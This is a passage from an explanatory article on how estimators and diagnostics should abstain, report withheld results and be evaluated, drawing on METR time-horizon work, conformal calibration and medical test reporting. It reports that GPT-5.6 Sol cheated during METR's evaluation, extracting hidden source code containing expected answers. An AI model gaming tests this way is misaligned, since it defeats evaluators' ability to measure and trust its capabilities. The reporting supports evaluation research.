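3. For each λ, use the largest share withheld at that value or any higher one, because loosening the thresholds doesn't always reduce the number of abstentions.
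4. Choose the smallest λ that satisfies the conformal formula with a target of 5%, counting each engine as one case.

Windows from the same engine can now depend on each other in any way, as long as the engines are exchangeable. A 5% target still requires at least 19 cases, but each case is now an engine, no matter how many windows it supplies. Arunkumar and colleagues had 100 engines and used half for calibration and half for testing.

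| Accepted predictions compared (k) | Withheld, calibrated by window | Withheld, calibrated by engine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

With k = 30, the original thresholds met the target, so the method did not change them. A long history is not always safe, though. In simulations of engines observed until they failed, calibration by window withheld 9.8% on average even with k = 30, and calibration by engine reduced this to 3.3%.

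The limit applies to the average engine. With k = 5, one engine in ten still lost at least 8.4% of its sound predictions after the new calibration. The engines used for calibration must also resemble those monitored later. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on one simulated fleet and ran the monitor on another whose operating conditions kept switching, the average loss was 4.0%, but it reached 6.1% in one of ten repetitions. The guarantee covers only false abstentions, and loosening the thresholds to meet it, by about 40% for k = 5, also lets more wrong predictions through.

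## What should be reported when the estimate is withheld?

When a gate rejects a case, the operator still has to decide what to show the reader. For the vibration alarm, the options range from a blank display to the rejected estimate with a warning beside it.

### Refusals with and without a reason

When an estimate is withheld, the reader usually needs to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. A refusal without a reason is enough if every cause calls for the same response. For example, a glucose meter can use one error code for several strip faults if the user has to repeat the test with a new strip in each case.

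| Reason | Detail to report with it | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | "100 rounds collected, more than 400 needed to detect 50% excess variance" | Collect more rounds |
| Too many dimensions | "100 sensors, but 100 rounds support fewer than 25" | Use fewer sensors |
| Shift detected | Which inputs have moved, and how far | Obtain some right answers under the new conditions |
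| Never tested | The nearest conditions that someone has tested | Run a validation study, and until then treat the accuracy as unknown |

If a report withholds an estimate without giving a reason, readers may not know what the gap means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, charts how long a task each model can complete on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR says there that it adds a public model once it has an estimate it "can stand behind". In early September 2026, it named three recent models without a figure (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and explained that it has limited capacity and skips some releases. It did not give a reason for each model, so readers could not tell whether METR had never measured a model or had measured it and distrusted the result.

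### Bounds and ranges

A laboratory that reports glucose as "greater than 500" gives a one-sided bound, which is appropriate only if the instrument can still correctly place the value above 500. The bound shows that a patient's glucose is dangerously high, but not whether it is below 600.

The econometrician Charles Manski developed a more general approach called partial identification, for example in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The researcher reports every value that is compatible with the data and with assumptions weak enough to defend. Suppose engineers want to know what share of 1,000 machines are faulty. Their gate admits 800 machines, and the diagnostic correctly finds that 40 of them are faulty. If r is the reporting rate, p the share of faulty machines among those reported and u the unknown share among the rest, the overall share is

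rp + (1 − r)u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall share is between rp and rp + (1 − r), which here is 4% to 24%. The width of this range equals the abstention rate, here 20 points, so unlike a confidence interval, it would not shrink with more machines.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If the unassessed machines are at least as likely to be faulty as the others, the lower end rises to 5%. If they are also at most twice as likely, the upper end falls to 6%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The engineers can report all three ranges with their assumptions, and readers who doubt an assumption can use a wider range.

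### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may work faster or slower than people do.

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, use estimates.
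2. Run the model six times on each task.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Such a curve can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. At t = h, the success rate is one half.

The estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than h. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people 8 hours or longer, so for the strongest models the crossing point depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

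| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 33 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours |
| 90% | 310 hours |

With one attempt at each of 31 tasks, a 70% success rate has a standard error of about 8 points. Lowering or raising the rate by that amount changes the estimated horizon from 33 hours to about 18 or 66. Unlike InfoNCE, which levels off beyond its range, the horizon estimate varies widely.

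### "At least 16 hours"

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the published result as a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

The wording resembles a laboratory's "greater than 500", but the laboratory has checked its instrument with samples near that limit. METR's estimates are already very uncertain below 16 hours. For example, Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

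The estimates may also be too high. In March, METR (2026) explained that errors in the recorded human times tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Such errors flatten the fitted curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer time. One approach gave a correction that would lower these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A measured 16 hours could correspond to 11 hours, or even to about 6. "At least 16 hours" is therefore best read as "the estimate is above the range in which METR trusts its tasks", not as a 95% lower limit on what the model can do.

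A trend can be more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not affect how fast they double. METR could therefore withhold individual horizons and still report the doubling time. The doubling time could also be biased if stronger professionals provided the times for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

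*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots. Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The plots show this difference, which a list of horizons would hide.

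When an estimator's valid range is too limited, the best remedy is a method that works beyond it. On November 20, 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The 16-hour notice was about the earlier suite, so it doesn't set the limit for the new one. Readers still needed an interim result during the more than six months between the notice and the update. A slower method can replace an interim result only if it produces an answer before the decision is made.

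### Three figures for one model

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported three estimates but considered none of them robust.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
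| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting all the attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and then all of them as successes, gives two results that resemble Manski's bounds, because nobody knows which of those tasks the model could have solved honestly. Discarding the attempts also requires an assumption, namely that the remaining tasks are enough to determine the curve. METR reports that discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks.

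Counting every cheating attempt as a failure is the most pessimistic treatment, so the lower end of the resulting interval, 5 hours, could serve as a rough lower bound, subject to errors in the human times. But METR also had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. Ruling that out requires an upper bound, and the data did not provide a useful one.

METR concluded that the model could not do this, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when the main estimate fails, but the trend is weak evidence here because it predicts what a typical new model can do, and the evaluation is meant to detect an exceptional one. METR's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the other benchmarks.

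Evaluators can also give a rough range. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well a later OpenAI model solves tasks without writing out its reasoning. The model had nearly reached the top of the test suite, so the evaluators estimated its time horizon at 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's separate estimate of 30 minutes, based only on mathematics, falls within that range. But this range is partly a judgment, whereas anyone who accepts Manski's stated assumptions can recalculate his.

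### Point estimates marked as descriptive

Sometimes a researcher can calculate a number but not its uncertainty. In *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*, Raju (2026) analyzed experiments that alter the activity of genes and measure how individual cells respond. Raju asked whether cells with the same alteration respond in the same direction, and whether this "coherence" is related to signs of cell stress after accounting for the size of the response and the quality of the cells.

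One dataset had only 24 alterations. Raju calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to new samples of 24 drawn from the originals with repeats allowed. These samples contain about 15 different alterations on average, and in some of them the model's variables became redundant, so the data could not determine their separate effects. Raju declared the intervals "not estimable", gave the point estimates as descriptions of the dataset, and excluded those estimates from every test of whether a relation held up.

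Even this dataset gave an interval for the simple correlation between coherence and response size, which was 0.945 (95% interval 0.836 to 0.984). A sample of 24 was enough for that correlation but not for the model with more variables, so a gate based on sample size has to specify the estimator it applies to.

A descriptive estimate should at least be reproducible. When Raju recomputed coherence with a neural network, three runs on the same 24 alterations gave agreement scores of 0.575, 0.633 and 0.630. In a dataset with 1,832 alterations, scores from repeated runs differed only in the fifth decimal place. Raju left the small dataset out of that comparison.

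Raju withheld another result entirely. Raju planned to match high-coherence alterations with low-coherence ones on the size of the response, and to compare the two groups only if they also differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations on several other properties. One of these properties was the number of genes detected, on which the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations in one dataset and 1.34 in another. Raju published these imbalances but not the comparison, so readers can see why the analysis failed without being given a result to quote.

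### Is a poor number better than none?

The case for publishing a doubtful estimate with a warning has support from a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). It says that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent who has coherent probabilities, updates them correctly and then chooses the best action. The agent can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. In symbols, if U(a) is the utility of action a and x is the evidence,

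E[max over a of E(U(a) | x)] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)].

On the left, the agent chooses after seeing x, and on the right, before seeing it. An agent who knows how often an estimate is wrong can discount it accordingly, so withholding it brings no benefit.

The vibration alarm example shows what the theorem requires. As before, a missed fault costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a technician's visit costs 0.5. Suppose 10% of machines are faulty. The estimator's verdict is always right when it works and is "alarm" or "clear" at random when it is broken. Without a verdict, the cheapest choice is to send a technician.

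| Share of flagged cases in which the estimator is broken | Average cost if the reader discounts correctly | Average cost if the reader believes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.76 |

A reader who discounts the verdicts correctly never does worse than 0.5. At 60%, this reader accepts "clear", because only 4.5% of machines with that verdict are faulty, but sends a technician after an "alarm". At 60% and 80%, a reader who believes every verdict would be better off without the number.

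To discount an estimate, a reader needs an error model, which here means knowing how often the estimator is broken and how it behaves when it is. A diagnostic usually abstains out of range because nobody has that information. Good's theorem still applies to a reader who guesses, but it guarantees an improvement only according to that reader's own probabilities. A reader who believes that 20% of flagged cases are broken, when the true share is 80%, will accept every "clear" and incur an average loss of 0.61, even with a technician's visit after every alarm.

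People may also be unable to ignore a number that they know is worthless. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 for those who saw it stop at 65.

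Warnings often fail to change decisions too. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Some overrides were probably correct, since many alerts concern minor risks. Neither result directly compares a flagged estimate with a withheld one, but both cast doubt on the assumption that readers discount flagged estimates as Good's agent would.

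The eWeek article *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stated the main problem in its headline. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quoted METR's warning, but only after describing the 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6's and less impressive than Claude Mythos's, a ranking that the data do not support. Both articles were about the evaluation itself, but someone who later copies 11.3 into a table of models could easily leave out the warning.

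The choice also depends on where the number appears. METR published all three figures in a report that explained why they differed, but its list of chart updates in early September did not include GPT-5.6 Sol. A point on the chart would not have shown that explanation. The R package loo similarly separates what it reports within one output, hiding the effective sample size but returning the estimate with a warning. If a diagnostic feeds an automatic decision, it is safer to leave the estimate out of the field that the decision uses and store it in a separate file for specialists.

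### An abstention is not a clean result

Software can accidentally treat an abstention as "no fault". Many programs represent a missing number as NaN, short for "not a number". Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, the comparison NaN > 4.1 is false, so an alarm set to go off when the estimate exceeds 4.1 will stay silent when there is no estimate. Engineers can prevent this by checking for a missing value first and giving it its own status, which every later program has to preserve.

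People make the same mistake when they summarize results. In the fleet of 1,000 machines, counting the 200 unassessed ones as healthy gives a fault rate of 4%. This is the bottom of Manski's range, so the summary presents the most optimistic assumption as if it were a measurement. Studies of diagnostic accuracy have their own rules for counting inconclusive results.

A valid analysis that finds nothing can also be too weak to count as a negative result. Raju's relation between coherence and cell stress met the main criteria only in the two largest datasets, and in the largest it disappeared when Raju measured the size of the response differently. Raju describes the three smaller datasets as "underpowered rather than negative". That fits the smallest, which has 24 alterations. A simple 5% test there would detect a correlation of −0.33 only about 35% of the time. One of the large datasets showed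 a correlation of that strength for genes involved in cell death. In the next smallest dataset, which has 87 alterations, the same test would detect it about 88% of the time. Raju's additional variables and stricter criteria lower both figures, but a negative result in the two larger of these three datasets is still some evidence against a relation that strong.

### Default actions

The machine will either keep running or stop even when the diagnostic can't assess it, so operators need a default action chosen in advance. Without one, they usually carry on as before, which treats "not assessable" as "no fault".

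The right default depends on the costs and on how likely a fault is when there is no estimate. With the costs above, if 2% of machines are faulty, letting an unassessed machine run costs 0.2 on average, less than the 0.5 it costs to send a technician. If 10% are faulty, letting it run costs 1 on average, so the engineers should send a technician.

An abstention can be evidence of a fault, because a damaged machine may produce unusual data. If the gate is three times as likely to reject data from a faulty machine as from a healthy one, a fault probability of 2% rises to 5.8% after a rejection. Letting the machine run then has an expected cost of 0.58, which is more than the cost of a visit. The engineers can estimate this ratio from past rejections after which technicians inspected the machine.

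Many safety systems have the default built into the equipment. Railways run an electric current through the rails and detect a train when its wheels short the circuit. A power failure also stops the current, so the system treats the track as occupied and the signal stays red, which delays trains but is usually safe.

An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its systems need a default other than stopping. When an airliner's speed sensors give conflicting readings, the autopilot may disconnect and leave the pilots in control. This happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009 after ice blocked the sensors. The crew did not recognize that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. If the default is to hand the decision to a person, that person needs to know what the system can no longer measure and have the training and time to act without that measurement.

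## How is an abstention rule evaluated?

To evaluate an abstention rule, engineers need to know both how often the diagnostic reports and how often it is wrong when it does. The error rate alone is not enough, because a rule that rejects nearly every case lets few bad estimates through but is of little use.

### What a low error rate can hide

Suppose the engineers test the vibration alarm on 1,000 machines, 200 of which are faulty. The gate admits 600 machines, including 100 of the faulty ones.

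| Result | Faulty machines | Healthy machines |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 25 |
| No alarm | 10 | 475 |
| Not assessable | 100 | 300 |

The alarm reports on 600 of the 1,000 machines, so its reporting rate, which machine-learning researchers call coverage, is 60%. It makes 35 errors on those 600 machines, so its selective risk, the error rate among reported cases, is 5.8%.

The alarm catches 90 of the 100 faulty machines that the gate admits, so its conditional power is 90%. The fleet has 200 faulty machines in total, so its operational power is 45%. The other 110 faulty machines get no alarm, though a buyer who saw only the 90% figure would expect about 20. The alarm wrongly clears 10 of the 110 and reports no result for the other 100, so what happens to those 100 depends on the default action.

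Engineers can usually lower the selective risk by reporting on fewer machines. With a stricter gate that admits only the 50 machines with the quietest readings, the diagnostic might be 100% accurate. But its reporting rate would be 5%, and if all 50 machines were healthy, its operational power would be zero.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off at every cutoff. Evaluators sort the cases by confidence, highest first, then compute the selective risk for the top case, the top two, and so on until all cases are included. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which rejecting more cases lowers both the selective risk and the reporting rate. This requires a confidence score that tends to rank wrong answers below right ones. The curve is flat on average if the score is random, and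 selective risk rises as the system reports less if the score is misleading.

Even a perfect confidence score can only select which answers to report, so the predictor's own accuracy limits how accurate the reported answers can be. If a predictor is right on a share p of all cases and reports on a share c, its accuracy among the reported cases is at most min(1, p/c). Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking this limit before comparing confidence scores. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients from their symptoms. For the rarest diseases, no model put the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. If one of these models reported on 10% of those cases, it could be right in at most 46% of the reported cases.

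An abstention rule that meets the limit still needs further evaluation. Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes by how well they explain a patient's symptoms, was right in 13.3% of the cases with the rarest diseases, so a perfect confidence measure could have selected a tenth of the cases with no errors. When Jiang and colleagues used the gap between Exomiser's two highest scores as the measure, Exomiser was right in 29.0% of the selected tenth. The highest score alone did not give a usable rule for when to report.

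### One number for the whole curve

The most common single number for comparing many methods is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all reporting rates. Lower values are better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In a test with 20 cases, if the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when the system reports one case, at least 50% when it reports two, and at least 33% when it reports three. That error adds 18 percentage points to AURC. An error in the tenth most confident answer adds 3.8 points, and an error in the least confident adds 0.25.

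This weighting can favor a system that is worse in every other respect. In the following example, both systems answer 20 cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranks of the wrong answers | 1, 19 and 20 | 10, 11, 12 and 13 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Chance that a wrong answer ranks below a right one | 67% | 56% |
| AURC | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| AUGRC | 5.8% | 9.5% |

System A is more accurate and better at ranking its errors, but AURC favors System B because of A's single error in first place.

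System A scores better on the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which Traub and colleagues propose instead. AUGRC replaces the selective risk with the generalized risk, the share of all cases that the system both reports and gets wrong. For the vibration alarm, this is 35/1,000, or 3.5%. The denominator stays fixed when the system reports fewer cases, so among 20 cases, an error ranked first counts 20 times as much as one ranked last, compared with 72 times as much under AURC.

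AUGRC also has a simple interpretation. If an evaluator draws two cases at random, it is the probability that the first is wrong and has the higher confidence of the two. In a large test, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy and A is the chance that a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one. At 90% accuracy, AUGRC is 5% for random confidence scores and 0.5% for a perfect ranking. If two confidence scores rank the answers of the same classifier, a is the same for both, so AUGRC orders them exactly as A does. Reporting A as well is then not an independent check.

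Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On one dataset, AURC favored a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking because its competitor made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so AURC partly measured errors in the labels.

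The choice of measure does not always matter. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compares two methods of selective prediction and reaches the same conclusions with both measures. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) considered AUGRC for their tests of Android malware detectors but kept a version of AURC because they wanted confident errors to count heavily. A detector that is confidently wrong about an app never sends it to an analyst. The two measures ranked their detectors similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. AURC's extra weight on confident errors is therefore reasonable for a system that will report on only a few cases, provided that the answer key is reliable.

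### Fixed targets, unfamiliar cases and unequal costs

An average over the whole curve includes reporting rates that nobody will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that one rule can have a better average than another because it does well at reporting rates of 50% to 70%, and still do worse at 80%. Engineers who know their reporting rate should compare rules at that rate.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) sets a fixed target instead. The reported cases must reach a stated accuracy, such as 95%, within each predicted class and within each true class. The best system is the one that meets the target while rejecting the fewest cases. The vibration alarm is right on 94% of the machines it reports on, but only 78% of its alarms are correct, so it would miss a 95% target.

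Ordinary risk–coverage tests also use only familiar cases, so they can't show whether a gate stops unfamiliar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) test an out-of-range gate and a confidence cutoff together in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They mix familiar and unfamiliar images and count an error whenever the system accepts an unfamiliar one. Their measure, DS-AURC, uses the best pair of cutoffs at each reporting rate. Adding an out-of-range score helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but made little difference when they were similar.

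DS-AURC overstates how well a system will perform in use, because the evaluator picks the cutoffs knowing the right answers. It can also be too strict for an estimator, since an estimate made outside the validated range may still be accurate. By contrast, a system that sorts photographs into 100 kinds of objects and animals is always wrong to accept a handwritten digit, because none of its labels is correct.

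Errors can also differ in cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave 20 language models 15,000 questions, half of which had no definite answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that can't be answered. Refusing an answerable question loses 2 points, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on how harmful the mistake would be. If the model is right with probability p, it should answer when

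p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L).

For L = 5, the model should answer if it is at least 50% sure, and for L = 20, at least 86%.

The summary score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, the most of any model, but refused only 62% of the unanswerable ones and scored 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score, 0.82, after answering 62% of the answerable questions correctly and refusing 92% of the unanswerable ones. Half the questions were unanswerable, which favors cautious models, so these scores would not carry over to users who mostly ask answerable questions. The order of the models also changed noticeably once the penalty for an unnecessary refusal reached 8. Other language models provided the values of L by comparing the questions in groups of four, and their ranking of 1,500 questions had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking by people.

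### How medicine counts inconclusive tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when a scan is unreadable or a sample is too small. The vibration alarm's three-by-two table follows a format that Stahlmann and colleagues trace to Simel and co-authors. Stahlmann and colleagues also describe advice to include only valid inconclusive results in this table and to list invalid and missing results separately. If the reference test can also be inconclusive, researchers add a third column.

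If the engineers drop the "not assessable" row, the alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a more conservative method, "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient is ill and as a false positive if the patient is healthy. This method gives the alarm a sensitivity of 45%, the same as its operational power, and a specificity of 475/800, or 59%. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions* applies the same method to lung biopsies that contained too little tissue to assess.

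Intention to diagnose is a worst case, because no single way of treating inconclusive results would produce both figures.

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 90% | 95% |
| All counted as positive | 95% | 59% |
| All counted as negative | 45% | 97% |
| Intention to diagnose | 45% | 59% |

If the operators have a default action, the row that matches it is the most informative. For example, if a technician visits every unassessed machine, the engineers should count the inconclusive results as positive.

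Dropping inconclusive results usually makes a test look more accurate, because those results tend to come from difficult cases. In CT scans of the heart's arteries, calcium deposits can make parts of a vessel unreadable. Researchers can count those parts as diseased or healthy, exclude them, or exclude the whole patient. If they exclude the patient, the study covers mainly people whose arteries are easy to see, and the measured accuracy may not apply to new patients.

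Some studies call the reporting rate the test's yield, meaning the share of results that are conclusive. For example, *Fibroadenoma of the breast in a South African population* reports yield alongside sensitivity and specificity for 91 women.

Many studies do not give enough information for readers to work this out. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reports on diagnostic accuracy, includes an item on how indeterminate results were handled. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019 and found that fewer than 20% reported this. Fewer than 20% also gave a table of test results against the reference standard, so readers usually could not recalculate the accuracy.

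### A pricing agent with two gates

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, evaluated a gate with rules they had fixed in advance. They studied a simulated agent that sets hotel prices. Its policy is a table in which each cell gives a price action for one combination of time, remaining rooms and market conditions. A fault changes the action in some cells by one step. Whoever monitors the agent sees only summaries of its behavior, so a fault in cells that the agent rarely visits leaves almost no trace.

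Zhu and Chang divided the policy into 24 components, one for each combination of four time periods, two levels of remaining rooms and three market conditions. They tested each component at three levels of demand, which gave 72 units. For each unit, they compared a reference stream from the fault-free agent with a current stream. Each stream had 15 batches of 160 simulated episodes.

1. The reference gate admits a unit if at least 14 of its 15 reference batches contain 12 or more observations of the component.
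2. The runtime gate requires 12 or more observations in both streams of the same pair of batches, for at least 14 of the 15 pairs. If each stream has one thin batch but in different pairs, only 13 comparisons are usable and the unit fails.
3. For an admitted unit, a pair of batches signals a change if either of two summaries of the agent's behavior differs enough between the streams. A change is stable if at least 14 of the 15 pairs signal it. To count as detected, a fault must produce a stable change both when it moves prices outward and when it moves them inward.

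The reference gate admitted 55 of the 72 units (76%), which came from 20 of the 24 components. The runtime gate admitted 54 of those 55, and the system abstained on the remaining one.

To measure false alarms, Zhu and Chang compared the reference stream with a second fault-free stream. None of the 20 admitted components produced a stable signal, so by the exact binomial bound, the true false-alarm rate is below 13.9% with 95% confidence. This met their limit of 20%, but a single false signal would have raised the bound to 21.6%. Even with a true rate of 5%, the study had only a 36% chance of meeting the limit. With 22 admitted components, it could have met the limit with one false signal.

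Although this quantity is called "stable false admission", it is the false alarm rate among admitted units. A false admission usually means a case that passes the gate even though its estimate is unreliable. That would include a unit in which the monitor can't detect a fault, and the result of 0 out of 20 gives no information about such units.

Zhu and Chang counted components because testing the same component at three demand levels does not provide three independent tests. Counting all 54 units would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, a much stronger claim from the same evidence. Even the 20 components are not fully independent, because the simulations shared random numbers, and Zhu and Chang state that the bound assumes independence.

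### Which faults the monitor detects

A fault is easier to detect if it affects cells that the agent often visits. Zhu and Chang define the affected traffic as the share of the fault-free agent's visits to a component that fall in the changed cells. A fault in 5 of 100 cells affects half of the traffic if those cells receive half of the visits, while a fault in 50 cells affects none if the agent never visits them.

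They planted faults that affected about 15% to 95% of the traffic. The table gives the detection rates for faults in randomly chosen cells.

| Affected traffic | Share of the 54 units that passed both gates | Share of the 55 that passed the reference gate | Share of all 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 31% | 31% | 24% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% | 51% |
| 75% | 96% | 95% | 72% |
| 95% | 100% | 98% | 75% |

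Zhu and Chang call the rate among the 54 units conditional and the rate among the 55 operational. Their operational rate counts the one runtime abstention but leaves out the 17 units that failed the reference gate. An operator who wants to know how many faults the monitor would catch anywhere in the policy needs the last column, which assumes that every unit is equally likely to have a fault. (A fault in a rarely visited component also affects few prices, so missing it may do less harm.)

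Traffic predicted detection better than the share of cells changed did. Zhu and Chang fitted a separate model for each predictor to 540 results from the two types of planted faults. The average log loss, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities match the outcomes, was 0.306 with traffic and 0.432 with the share of cells changed (95% interval for the difference: 0.059 to 0.192). The typical probability assigned to the actual outcome was therefore 74% with traffic and 65% with the share of cells changed. Adding the type of fault to the traffic model lowered the log loss by only 0.0015.

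For a monitor of this kind, the gate should therefore depend on how often the agent visits a component, which can change with demand. When demand is higher, rooms sell faster and the agent spends more time in low-inventory cells. A separate detector flagged the changes in demand in 29 of 30 batches and triggered a recalculation of which components to admit. But Zhu and Chang reused the old reference data for that recalculation, so the study does not show that an update would repair an outdated gate.

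The results come from one simulator with 24 components, and every fault changed prices by one step. The final test used new random seeds but the same three levels of demand. It is therefore evidence that the gates work under known conditions, but not that they would work with another agent or in an unfamiliar market.

### What a sound test contains

A test of the gate needs cases from inside the validated range to reveal false abstentions, and cases from outside it to reveal false admissions. Many should lie close to the boundary, because a gate can stop all the extreme cases and still fail on moderate ones, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. For the vibration alarm, which needs more than four rounds per sensor to detect 50% excess variance, the engineers could test three to six rounds per sensor as well as one and 20.

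An evaluator must know what the system would have reported to count false abstentions. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats withheld predictions as missing data and estimates how they would have scored. Engineers who own the system can save the withheld estimates and later compare them with the true values.

The engineers should also test the gate on kinds of shift they did not use to set the threshold. If they calibrated it on data from hot and cold weather, they could test it on machines with a different make of sensor. They should count each machine as one case and check whether the gate rejects some groups of machines more often than others.

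Evaluators should fix the accuracy criterion, the gate and the method for setting its threshold before they see the results. When Herzog and colleagues tested malware detectors over 30 months, they fixed each month's threshold in advance, but not the method for setting it. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps per month over the previous six months, and they left it unchanged for the month. They chose this method because it kept the number of rejections closer to the target than two alternatives did. They scored the accepted apps by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

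For most of the detectors, abstaining lowered the F1 score. A detector with low confidence in its borderline alarms will withhold many correct ones along with the errors. Suppose it catches 80 malicious apps, misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.80. If it then withholds 30 correct alarms, 5 misses and 5 false alarms, the score falls to 0.77. The drop is visible only when this score is compared with the detector's score when it always reports.

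A second comparison, between a complicated gate and a simple cutoff on sample size, shows whether the complicated gate is worth having. The next table adds invented results for the simpler rules to the example of 1,000 machines. As before, a missed fault costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a technician's visit 0.5, and every abstention leads to a visit.

| Rule | Machines reported | Missed faults | False alarms | Average cost |
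|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report | 1,000 | 70 | 85 | 0.785 |
| Never report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Report if there are enough rounds per sensor | 600 | 16 | 30 | 0.390 |
| Full gate | 600 | 10 | 25 | 0.325 |

The full gate saves 0.46 per machine compared with always reporting, but the simple cutoff saves 0.395. The more complicated gate is worthwhile only if the additional 0.065 per machine covers the cost of building it and keeping it valid. The full gate produced only six fewer missed faults and five fewer false alarms than the cutoff, so the engineers would also need a larger test to be sure the difference is not due to chance.

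## Does abstaining bias the results that are still reported?

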